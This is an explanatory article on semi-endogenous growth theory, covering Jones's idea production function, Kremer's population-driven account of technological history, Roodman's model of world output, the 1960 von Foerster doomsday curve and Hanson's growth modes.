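# Population size and long-run technological growth in semi-endogenous models

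## How people, ideas and growth are linked in the models

Semi-endogenous growth theory explains long-run growth in living standards by the new ideas that researchers find. It assumes that proportional improvements in technology get harder to find as technology advances. These premises imply that technology can keep growing at a steady rate only while the number of researchers keeps growing, which in the very long run requires a growing population. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave the theory its standard form in 1995, although Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had already derived the link between population growth and income growth in the 1960s.

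These models are meant to explain why modern growth has been so steady. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Robert Solow's 1956 model attributed sustained growth to technological progress but left the progress itself unexplained. Endogenous growth models treat technology as the product of people's activity within the economy. *Robustness issues and scale effects* (Groth, 2016) defines growth as fully endogenous if it can continue without growth in any outside factor, and semi-endogenous if it needs such support, for instance from a growing labour force. Groth warns that the two types of model often share the same equations and differ only in the value of one parameter, even though their names suggest a deeper difference.

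### Nonrivalry

Until recently, millions of children in developing countries died of diarrhoea, partly because parents withheld fluids from a sick child. Oral rehydration therapy is a recipe for rehydrating these children: a few cheap minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives it as a favourite example of the economist's. Each packet of the salts can treat only one child, so economists call it rival. They call the recipe nonrival because it can save any number of children at once without being used up.

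Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, largely for a 1990 paper that built a theory of growth on the distinction between rival and nonrival inputs. He describes a nonrival input as one that costs a great deal to produce the first time and nothing to produce again. Nothing in an idea itself limits the number of people who can use it, though a patent or a trade secret can keep people from using it, and a society can lose it altogether, as happened with Roman concrete.

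The consequence for growth comes from a simple argument about copying. To double the output of a factory that packs rehydration salts, a firm can build an identical factory next door, with identical machines, workers and materials. It does not have to discover the recipe again. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, and if the recipe improves at the same time, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In its simplest form the production of goods is

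Y = A^σ × (number of workers making goods)

where Y is output, A is the technology level (the stock of useful ideas), and σ is a positive number that measures how much ideas matter to production. If a fixed share s of the population does research and everybody else makes goods, output per person is A^σ × (1 − s).

The A in that formula is the total stock of ideas, not the amount per person. Physical capital works differently. A million office workers need a million computers, so their productivity depends on computers per worker, but they can all use the same spreadsheet code once somebody has written it, as Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. A larger population produces more cars and more ideas. The extra cars don't raise the number per person, but growth in the total stock of ideas is enough to make each person richer.

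### The idea production function

It remains to say how fast people add to the stock. The models do this with one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the yearly addition to technology. L is research effort, the number of people looking for new ideas, and δ is a constant for their productivity. L has to include researchers in all the countries that learn from one another. Nobody supposes that Singapore or Luxembourg grows only on the discoveries of its own residents. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is the more useful form:

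growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

More researchers push the growth rate up, through the numerator. Past progress pushes it down, through the denominator, if β is positive.

The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much the output of ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of ideas, but if λ is one half, output rises by only 41 percent, because some researchers repeat one another's work or spend time on coordination. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect and takes λ to be at most 1. Jones allows higher values. One argument for them is that a larger population permits closer intellectual contact and finer specialisation, which could make each researcher more productive.

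The difficulty exponent, β, governs how quickly progress gets harder, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. Each time technology doubles, the growth rate that the same research staff can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. At β = 1, the growth rate halves as technology doubles, so the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help later ones, and the yearly additions grow, though proportionally less than technology does. If β is above 1, the yearly additions shrink.

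Older papers write the exponent on A as φ, where φ = 1 − β, so a β of 3 is a φ of −2. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) uses ψ instead of λ. Its model of world population since prehistory is among the best known in this literature.

### Three cases

Suppose first that β is zero. The denominator drops out and the growth rate is δL^λ, which is proportional to the number of researchers when λ is 1. A constant number of researchers produces exponential growth for ever. Romer's 1990 model has this form, as do the models that Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, published soon afterwards. In these models, any policy that permanently raises the share of people in research permanently raises the growth rate, which gives governments a good deal of power over growth. But if the population grows exponentially, the growth rate of income must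 also grow exponentially, and Jones (1998) observes in *Growth* that twentieth-century experience contradicts this.

A further, theoretical objection is that growth at a constant rate with a constant staff requires β to be exactly zero. Groth, following Solow, explains that with a fixed population, a β slightly below zero sends output to infinity in finite time, while a β slightly above it makes growth gradually die away. Groth accepts β = 0 as an approximation that makes the mathematics much simpler when the true value is close to zero, but thinks it usually has to be closer than the evidence warrants. Jones's objection concerns the purpose of the theory, since nonrivalry is no longer essential when β is zero. Living standards would rise exponentially even if knowledge were as rival as a machine, because the assumption about research already guarantees it.

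Now let β be positive and hold L constant. The numerator of the growth rate stays put while every discovery enlarges the denominator, so growth slows. The exact path takes one line of algebra. Multiply both sides of the idea production function by βA^(β−1): the left side becomes the rate of change of A^β, and the right side becomes the constant βδL^λ. So A^β rises along a straight line, which means that

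A(t) = A₀ × (1 + β g₀ t)^(1/β)

where A₀ is the starting level and g₀ the starting growth rate. The growth rate after t years is g₀ / (1 + β g₀ t). It falls towards zero, yet the level of technology eventually passes any bound one cares to name. With β = 3 and an initial growth rate of 1 percent a year, technology takes about 233 years to double. The next doubling takes almost 1,900 years, eight times as long, and each later one is eight times longer again. Steady growth at 1 percent would have produced a doubling every 70 years.

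Economists disagree about what to call this. Alwyn Young wrote in 1998 that without strong enough spillovers from old ideas to new ones, development "grinds to a halt". Groth, Koch and Steger (2010), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, reply that exponential growth and stagnation are two ends of a continuum, and that growth which keeps slowing but never stops lies between them. However, the path above assumes that society keeps the same number of people in research as the returns dwindle. In a version of their model, a planner chooses how many people do research. If the planner discounts the future at a constant rate, everybody eventually moves into producing goods and income stops rising. If the planner weighs all generations equally, research can continue, and growth continues with it.

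The remaining case has β above zero and a research workforce that grows at a constant rate n. The numerator L^λ then grows at rate λn. The denominator A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Their ratio, which is the growth rate of technology, can be constant only if they grow equally fast, so that

steady growth rate of A = λn / β

and income per person grows at σ times that rate. The economy tends towards this path from either side. When technology grows faster than λn/β, the denominator gains on the numerator and growth slows down, and when technology grows more slowly the opposite happens. The result does not depend much on the exact shape of the equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives the same ratio for a general research function, with local elasticities in place of fixed exponents; it holds exactly while growth is constant and approximately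 when growth is nearly so.

Convergence can fail in some variants. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) use a discrete-time model in which old knowledge becomes obsolete. If existing knowledge makes discovery difficult enough, a period of unusually advanced technology produces too few new ideas to replace the obsolete ones. The stock of knowledge then falls, research becomes easy again, and the economy overshoots in the other direction. They present the parameter values behind their more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, not a description of any actual economy.

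In the long run, n has to be the growth rate of the population. The research workforce can grow faster than that while the share of people doing research rises, but the share cannot pass 100 percent. Critics have asked whether Jones merely replaces one arbitrary assumption with another, since he rejects β = 0 as an arbitrary assumption of proportional growth in ideas but then assumes proportional growth in people. He answers that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, and that no comparable process makes ideas do so. This is a good reason to think that a population can grow exponentially, but whether it does depends on how many children people decide to have.

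### Levels and growth rates

If λ = 1 and β = 3, which Jones considers roughly consistent with aggregate data for the United States, a research workforce that grows by 1 percent a year makes technology grow by a third of a percent a year. The number of researchers then doubles about every 70 years. Technology takes about 210 years to double, and the number of researchers grows eightfold in that time.

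Suppose the research workforce doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 1 percent a year. At first technology advances twice as fast, at two thirds of a percent a year, because twice as many people are working from the same stock of ideas. But faster progress makes the work get harder sooner, so the growth rate gradually falls back to a third of a percent. On the steady path A is proportional to L^(λ/β), so the doubling eventually leaves technology 2^(1/3) times as high as it would otherwise be, a gain of about 26 percent. Economists call this a level effect, as distinct from a growth effect, which would change the growth rate permanently.

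With β = 0 the same event has a growth effect. An economy with a constant research staff and technology growing at a third of a percent a year would, after a doubling of the staff, grow at two thirds of a percent for good. Working the two examples forward gives these figures:

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate, β = 3 | Technology above its old path, β = 3 | Growth rate, β = 0 | Technology above its old path, β = 0 |
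|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 0% | 0.67% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.50% | 10% | 0.67% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.41% | 18% | 0.67% | 40% |
| 200 | 0.36% | 23% | 0.67% | 95% |
| 400 | 0.34% | 26% | 0.67% | 279% |

After 40 years the two economies differ by only a few percentage points, which would be easy to miss in real data, but after four centuries they have little in common. How long they stay similar depends mainly on β. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2 percent would take about 14 years to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 percent if β = 3, but about 203 years if β = 0.2. When β is low, ideas get harder to find only slowly, and a level effect can look like a growth effect for longer than anyone has kept good statistics.

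In a semi-endogenous model, many factors have only level effects. One is the share of the population in research. Another is education, on the usual assumption that each year of schooling raises a person's productivity by a fixed percentage. Twenty years of schooling produce better researchers than ten, but if every generation gets twenty years, researchers do not keep improving from one generation to the next. Population size also has only a level effect. If two economies share no ideas and differ only in population size, the larger will be richer, but both will grow at the same rate. Groth calls this a weak scale effect. A strong scale effect, in which a larger economy grows permanently faster, occurs in models with β = 0.

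In the 1990s, Young, Pietro Peretto and others tried to keep growth going without population growth while avoiding the strong scale effect. They let the number of products increase with the population. If a country with twice as many people also has twice as many product lines, each line has the same number of researchers as before, and a constant share of the population in research can sustain growth within every line. Jones shows that this result requires the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, each line's research staff grows and the strong scale effect returns. If it rises faster, each line's staff shrinks and long-run growth again depends on population growth. The result also still requires β to be zero within each line.

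### Hyperbolic growth

All the steady paths so far are exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. Hyperbolic growth is faster because the growth rate rises with the level. If a quantity's growth rate is proportional to its size, the growth rate doubles whenever the quantity does. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that 25, then 12½, and so on. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to 200 years, when the formula reaches infinity.

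This happens when the growth rate rises as any positive power ε of the level, not only when the two are proportional. Each doubling takes 1/2^ε as long as the one before, so the total time is still finite. The algebra is the same as for a constant research staff, but with β negative. A^β falls linearly over time, and A becomes infinite when A^β reaches zero.

World population roughly followed this pattern for a long time. In the estimates Kremer compiled, it nearly doubled in 700 years, from 220 million in the year 800 to 425 million in 1500. It then took about 300 years to reach 900 million in 1800, 120 years to reach 1.8 billion in 1920, and only 50 years to reach 3.7 billion in 1970. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to the data and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth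 slowed instead. The growth rate in Kremer's table peaks at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then declines.

Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. On this reading, the equation must stop applying before the date at which it gives infinity, but a hyperbola can still be the best description of the years leading up to that date. Ord also distinguishes hyperbolic growth from other kinds of growth that are faster than exponential. For example, if dA/dt equals A × log(A), technology grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date. Romer's model with a growing population behaves in much the same way. The power laws that economists usually use can't produce this intermediate kind of growth, because under them anything faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date.

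The examples so far have treated the size of the research workforce as given from outside. Suppose instead that it depends on technology, so that L is proportional to A^m for some positive number m. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + λm − β)

This is the equation for a constant workforce with β − λm in place of β. If λm is smaller than β, growth still slows, but less than with a constant workforce. If the two are equal, growth is exponential without outside support, and if λm is larger, growth is hyperbolic, no matter how much harder ideas have become to find. The literature offers two settings in which technology might enlarge the research workforce in this way. One is a Malthusian economy, in which better technology feeds more people. The other is research by AI systems, where more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them.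 *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes these efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor".

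## The view that population size drove technology throughout history

For most of history, better technology fed more people but left the average person about as poor as before. In such a Malthusian economy, growth is hyperbolic if the extra people produce enough extra ideas, and Kremer argued in 1993 that they did. More people made more inventions, the inventions supported more people, and growth kept accelerating. It slowed only when parents became rich enough to want fewer children.

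Growth theorists had usually dismissed this implication of their models because China and India had huge populations but low research productivity, while some small countries were rich. Kremer replied that comparisons between countries prove little when ideas can travel between them. A fair test has to cover the whole world over a long period, or compare regions that had no contact with one another, and he tried both.

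### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1960 the economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors, and Julian Simon made the same argument in the 1970s. If one person in a million makes a useful discovery, ten million people will make ten and a hundred million will make a hundred. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use all of them. Kuznets suspected that discoveries rise more than proportionally with population, since innovation concentrates in cities.

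Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that need drives innovation, because people adopt more productive farming methods when they become too numerous for the old ones to feed. In 1988 Ronald Lee combined her argument with Malthus's to get a feedback loop in which population and technology raise each other at an accelerating pace. Kremer's model has the same loop, but he doubts that need drives it. If hardship makes people invent, rising incomes should make them invent less, yet over most of history income and the pace of invention rose together. Kuznets's mechanism avoids this difficulty because the total amount of invention depends on the number of people, and a comfortable person can be as inventive as a hungry one.

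### From technology to population and back

Kremer's simple model needs three assumptions. Write p for population and suppose that the amount of land is fixed. Output is then

Y = A × p^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, because additional workers on the same land add less and less. Dividing by p gives income per person, A / p^s, with s = 1 − α. From here on, s stands for land's share of output (not for the share of people in research, as before). Kremer regards one third as a generous estimate. Landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop, and even very poor economies do things other than farming.

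The next assumption comes from Malthus. Population grows when income is above some fixed level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. If it adjusts at once, income always equals ȳ, and therefore

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/s)

With s = 1/3, population is proportional to the cube of technology, so doubling A supports eight times as many people at the same standard of living. In general, population grows 1/s times as fast as technology.

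Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and inventions raise technology in proportion to its level. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, and with the whole population in place of the research workforce:

growth rate of A = δ × p

Multiplying by 1/s turns this into the growth rate of population:

growth rate of p = (δ/s) × p

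So the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. If population starts at p₀, then p(t) = 1 / (1/p₀ − δt/s), which reaches infinity after s/(δp₀) years.

Other theories imply a different relation between population size and growth. If technology advanced at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, population would grow exponentially, at the same rate whatever its size. Biologists who study animals with a limited food supply often use a logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls as numbers rise. Data on population size and growth can therefore distinguish between these theories.

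### When ideas get harder to find

The assumption that β is zero is not essential. Kremer also uses the general research equation that Jones had proposed in a 1992 draft. The growth rate of technology is then δ × p^λ / A^β. In the Malthusian economy A equals ȳ × p^s, so A^β is proportional to p^(sβ). Substituting this and multiplying by 1/s again gives

growth rate of p = constant × p^(λ − sβ)

Growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than sβ. This can happen even if ideas get harder to find as technology advances, because a Malthusian population can grow a lot with little technological advance. With s = 1/3, a doubling of population requires only a 26 percent rise in A. The doubling multiplies research output by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides the growth rate by only 2^(β/3). If λ and β are both 1, the population growth rate is proportional to p^(2/3). If people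 can also accumulate capital, land's share might be as low as a tenth, which would raise the exponent to 0.9.

The population record can identify the combined exponent λ − sβ, but not λ and β separately. An exponent of 1 is consistent with λ = 1 and β = 0, but also with λ = 0 and β = −3, in which case technological growth depends on the existing level of technology and not on population. Kremer rejects that alternative on modern evidence. With β = −3, each doubling of technology multiplies its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold. Kremer concedes that β might have been strongly negative until recently and positive now, but he finds it more plausible that research requires researchers. If β is at least zero, a combined exponent of about 1 implies that λ is about 1 or more.

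To obtain separate values, Kremer adds the steady-growth formula from Jones's model, at the suggestion of the economist Robert Lucas. Suppose that productivity in modern economies grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent. The formula λn/β then gives λ = 2β. The historical record gives λ − β/3 = 1. Substituting one into the other yields 5β/3 = 1, so

β = 3/5 and λ = 6/5

With these values, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.3, so researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. The estimate is sensitive to the rate of productivity growth. If productivity grew by 1 percent instead of 2, both exponents would be 3/2. The calculation also assumes that modern economies are on their steady growth path and that the research workforce grows no faster than the population.

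The general model also allows for poor, populous countries that do little research. Suppose an inventor's productivity rises with income. A sudden increase in population, with technology unchanged, makes everyone poorer and each inventor less productive. When s = 1/3, total research then falls only if productivity rises faster than the cube of income. Over centuries this effect disappears, because in the Malthusian economy population grows in response to better technology and income per person stays the same.

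### Why population growth slowed

The simple model is wrong about the last century, when incomes rose sharply and population growth first levelled off and then declined. Kremer therefore drops the assumption that population adjusts at once. In the full model, population growth depends on income. It is negative at starvation incomes and zero at ȳ. As income rises above ȳ, population growth first increases because fewer people die young, then falls. It falls because higher wages, especially for women, increase the income parents give up to raise children, and because parents spend more on each child's education.

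Income stays constant only if population grows 1/s times as fast as technology. As population rises, technology grows faster, so the rate of population growth needed to keep income constant rises too. But population grows faster only if people are somewhat better off, so income rises slowly. Eventually the required rate exceeds the fastest rate at which population can grow at any income. From then on, population grows too slowly to hold income constant, so incomes rise quickly, and higher incomes lower birth rates.

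Later growth depends on β and on how many children rich people have. If β is positive and population keeps growing at rate n, income per person eventually grows at (λ/β − s) × n, or about 1.7 percent a year for Kremer's exponents and n = 1 percent. If rich populations shrink, the number of people tends to zero. This part of the theory deserves less credit than the account of the earlier acceleration, because Kremer already knew that birth rates had fallen when he wrote the model, and the model gives no date for the turning point.

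### World population since one million BC

For his worldwide test, Kremer combined population estimates from several sources. The earliest are Edward Deevey's, which begin with *Homo erectus*, a species Kremer includes because it made tools. From 10,000 BC to 1900 he used an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and for later dates mostly United Nations figures. He then regressed population growth (in percent a year) in 37 periods on the population at the start of each period (in billions). If population has no effect on technology, the coefficient on population should be zero.

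| Periods | Coefficient (standard error) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | 0.92 |
| All 37, longer periods weighted more | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.62 |
| After 200 BC | 0.537 (0.033) | 0.91 |
| After 200 BC, longer periods weighted more | 0.548 (0.038) | 0.79 |
| 11 nearly equal periods after 200 BC | 1.11 (0.155) | 0.85 |

A coefficient of 0.524 means that population growth is about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. The weighted versions give more influence to long periods, over which wars and epidemics average out. The coefficient is higher with equal periods of about 200 years because population and its growth rate rise considerably within each period. Estimates by three other demographers also show growth rising with population, as do separate figures for Europe, China and India. Random errors in the old figures would tend to hide the relation,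 because underestimating the population at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast.

In the simple model, the fitted line should also pass through zero. It does almost exactly in the full sample, but the intercept is clearly negative in two of the three versions that start after 200 BC.

The relation also holds before the industrial age. Kremer calculates that population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. The trend is noisier over shorter periods. In regressions that give all periods equal weight, it loses statistical significance by the usual standards during the decline of the Roman Empire, during the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and in the early seventeenth century.

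The most recent periods, in which population was large and grew fast, have most of the influence on the unweighted regression line, so its R² of 0.92 does not mean that it fits the whole million years closely. The line fits earlier times poorly. It implies that the 4 million people of 10,000 BC would have grown to about 5 million by the year 1, but Kremer's table has 170 million. The regression establishes that large populations grew faster than small ones, but not that one constant of proportionality held from the Stone Age to the twentieth century.

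Kremer also estimated the exponent λ − sβ instead of assuming that it is 1. With longer periods weighted more, he obtained 1.03 for the whole record and 1.22 for the record up to 1960. With equal weights, the figures were 1.43 and 0.91. The standard errors of about 0.1 understate the uncertainty, because changing the weights or the end date moves the estimate by 0.19 to 0.52. Kremer advises readers to treat the estimates with caution, though all four are well above zero.

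### Regions separated by the sea

Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. For more than ten thousand years, people in the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island had almost no contact with one another. Kremer assumes that these regions began with similar technology and population density. The larger regions would have had more people, and hence more inventors, so they should have advanced faster.

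By 1500, the regions ranked technologically as he expected. The Old World was the most advanced. The Aztecs and Maya came next, with farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians also lacked many of the mainland Australians' tools, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, bone needles and stone tools with handles, and could not make fire. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

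Kremer reasons that if technology had nothing to do with population, the four inhabited regions could have ranked technologically in any of 24 orders, so the chance of matching the order of land area would have been 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers that chance to 1 in 120.

Kremer then attempted a numerical prediction. He took the initial density to be 0.031 people per square kilometre everywhere and chose δ/s so that the Old World would reach its actual density in 1500. The same value gives predictions for the other regions:

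| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

In these figures, Australia has more than a hundred times the land of Tasmania but a population density of the same order, while the Old World has only eleven times the land of Australia but more than 150 times the density. The model reproduces this pattern because its growth is hyperbolic, which means it is almost imperceptible for a long time and then very fast.

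The comparison supports the model's ranking of the regions much better than its numerical predictions. For the Americas, the model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density. Kremer's population figure for the Americas is already among the lowest, so other estimates would widen the gap. The comparison also requires the constant δ/s to be about six times as large as in the regression on world population. At that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by about 1.4 percent a year in 1500, more than five times the rate in Kremer's table for the whole world, and would have reached infinity some 70 years later. Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, such as errors in the initial population or an overly simple research equation.

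Land quality could also explain part of the ranking. More than half of Australia is desert, and Kremer accepts that it may have started with a lower population density for this reason. He also uses this to explain why Tasmania, with its gentler climate, might have had as many people per square kilometre as the mainland despite worse technology. Tools are better evidence than densities because poor land does not explain why the Tasmanians, who had better land, had fewer tools.

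Another rival explanation is that the continents differed in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) makes the best-known case for it. Eurasia had most of the suitable large animals and many of the best cereals, and its east–west axis let crops spread through similar climates. Larger land masses also tend to have more species, so land area, population and the number of useful species are correlated, and four regions are too few to separate their effects. The odds of 1 in 24 assume that nothing else correlated with land area affects technology.

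But domestication can hardly explain why technology differed between Tasmania and mainland Australia, since nobody farmed in either place. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. Diamond himself, in a 1993 article that Kremer cites, attributed the island's simple technology to its small population. This pair of regions is therefore the best evidence in the comparison that population size affects technology. It mainly shows how a group of a few thousand people can lose skills, though, and an explanation of that loss need not explain why hundreds of millions of people invent faster than tens of millions.

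Kremer counts ancient Britain as evidence for his view. It fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, until immigrants brought farming and later metalworking. This fits his view because an isolated population can draw on fewer inventors, but it would also fit if having an advanced neighbour mattered, regardless of the total number of people in contact. The boundaries of the regions are also debatable. Kremer treats sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World because some ideas crossed the Sahara, although very few did. Treating it as a separate region and starting with 10 million people worldwide raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, which is closer to the actual figure but still too low.

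### Simulating the industrial revolution

In Kremer's full model, incomes must eventually take off, but he did not try to reproduce the timing. Jones (2001) built a model to do this in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* It had to generate thousands of years in which technology and population grew while living standards barely moved, followed by a sharp rise in consumption within two centuries. The data Jones (1999) released with a draft of the paper begin in 25,000 BC and use Kremer's population figures. The model advances in 25-year steps.

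In the simulation, technology and birth rates both respond to what people do. Ideas get harder to find, with a β of 0.5, but while people are poor, better technology leads to more children, some of whom grow up to have new ideas. This loop is one of two forces behind the take-off in Jones's results. The other is a change in institutions. As property rights improve, inventors keep more of the value of their inventions, so more people work on new ideas. The rise in inventors' share of output is the most important single factor in the simulated transition to modern growth.

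Jones's account gives population a smaller role than Kremer's does. Population size alone makes a take-off likely at some point, but the date also depends on what share of people look for ideas and how much they earn from doing so. If Jones is right, two worlds with the same population history could industrialise centuries apart. The simulation shows that this mechanism is sufficient to produce a transition like the actual one, but it is not direct evidence of how much inventors earned before 1800.

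### Roodman's model of world output

Population is a poor measure of technology once birth rates fall, because better technology then makes people richer instead of more numerous. World output, which is population times income per person, captures both effects. David Roodman, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, used it for a statistical model of the very long run in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), which he posted as a preprint only in May 2026. In the theory he starts from, steady growth almost never occurs if people reinvest output in everything that produces it, including capital, technology and the population itself. Depending on where it starts, the economy either decays or accelerates towards infinity.

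The model that he fits to the data has a single variable, world output Y:

growth rate of Y = a × Y^B − d + random shocks

Here a measures how productively people reinvest, d is a constant rate of loss, and B is the scale exponent, the counterpart of Kremer's λ − sβ. Each shock affects later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention of the wheel would have made every later development come sooner. Actual history is one of many paths that the same equation could have produced. Kremer's method adds a separate error to each period and does not carry its effects into later periods. In a test on artificial histories, Roodman found that his method recovers the exponent with less than half as much scatter as Kremer's.

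His preferred estimate uses output since 10,000 BC, with one observation per decade after 1950. His estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the accelerating part of growth by about 46 percent. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions for them. In simulations starting from output in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

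Shifting all the ancient figures up or down within their presumed margins of error moves the median year only to 2043 or 2050. The starting date matters more for what the model implies about the past. If the series begins a million years ago, the chance in the fitted model that the human economy would ever take off is about 2 percent. If it begins in 10,000 BC, take-off is almost certain. Roodman thinks the emergence of language may have changed the process too much for one equation to cover both periods, and he gives somewhat more weight to the shorter series.

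The same equation fitted to population alone gives an exponent about half Kremer's estimate of 1.03 and a median explosion year of 2175. The model fails for income per person, where its typical simulated path explodes before 6600 BC. Roodman also considered testing each continent separately, which would have extended Kremer's comparison of isolated regions, but McEvedy and Jones give only seven estimates for the Americas up to 1500.

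Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. The model leaves out natural resources, people's choices as conditions change, and the time innovations take to spread. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, simulated output rose sharply and then fell to zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and he names AI as the most plausible cause if growth does accelerate greatly again. The model also errs systematically, predicting growth that is too slow during the industrial revolution and too fast since 1960. Critics dispute whether a single smooth curve can describe the record.

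### The doomsday of November 2026

In 1960, von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast that world population would become infinite in late 2026, a date that has now arrived. They fitted 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found that population was close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date, with a typical error of about 7 percent. They had no economic model, but their curve is nearly the same as the one Kremer later derived, in which the population growth rate is proportional to population.

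Von Foerster and his coauthors chose the exact day because it was von Foerster's birthday, the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Their paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that past patterns will simply continue, and to persuade people to limit population growth themselves. The authors still took the quality of the fit seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and inferred that people in 1960 could predict it to within about ten.

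For a long time events seemed to bear them out. Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 under the title *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. A comparison of the 1960 formula with Kremer's population figures shows why the total was such a poor guide:

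| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | | |

The population growth rate had stopped rising by the 1970s, but the population stayed above the curve for about two more decades because it had started out above it. After that, the curve quickly rose far above the population. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, whereas the actual population only recently passed 8 billion. The gap arose because people chose to have fewer children, which the formula does not account for.

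The failure does not count against Kremer's explanation of the earlier acceleration, since his full model includes falling birth rates. But it shows that a good fit to past data reveals little about how a trend will end. Data from before 1960 could not show the income at which parents would start having smaller families, because most of the world had never been that rich. Even the predicted date of infinite population was less certain than its stated margin of error suggested. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and one that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if population growth rises with population to the power 0.85 instead of 1.

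Roodman's results are a reason for caution, as are the growth rates in the table. In his model, output growth should have kept accelerating after 1960, but successive observations fall lower and lower in the model's predicted range, even though total output is still rising.

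## The view that growth rose in separate jumps, and what the population record can decide

Kremer and Roodman each use a single equation for very long stretches of history. Many economic historians think instead that growth was slow and roughly steady for thousands of years and sped up during a few transitions, chiefly the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. They attribute these transitions to causes such as a new source of energy or better institutions, rather than to a larger number of inventors.

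Both sides accept that growth rose a great deal between 1500 and 1950, but they disagree about the millennia before that. If Kremer is right, growth should have risen gradually as the world's population increased a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and 1500. On the rival account, it need not have risen at all once farming had spread. The population figures for these millennia are very poor.

### Hanson's growth modes

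The economist Robin Hanson put the rival account into a formula. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he revised in 2000, world output is a sum of terms that each grow exponentially:

Y(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each T is a doubling time, and each c sets the size of its term. Hanson calls the terms growth modes, and one can picture them as sectors of the economy, each growing at a constant rate. Farming starts as a tiny sector in a world of hunters and grows faster than hunting. The growth rate of the whole economy is the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by size, so it barely changes while farming is small, then climbs to farming's rate as farming becomes most of the economy.

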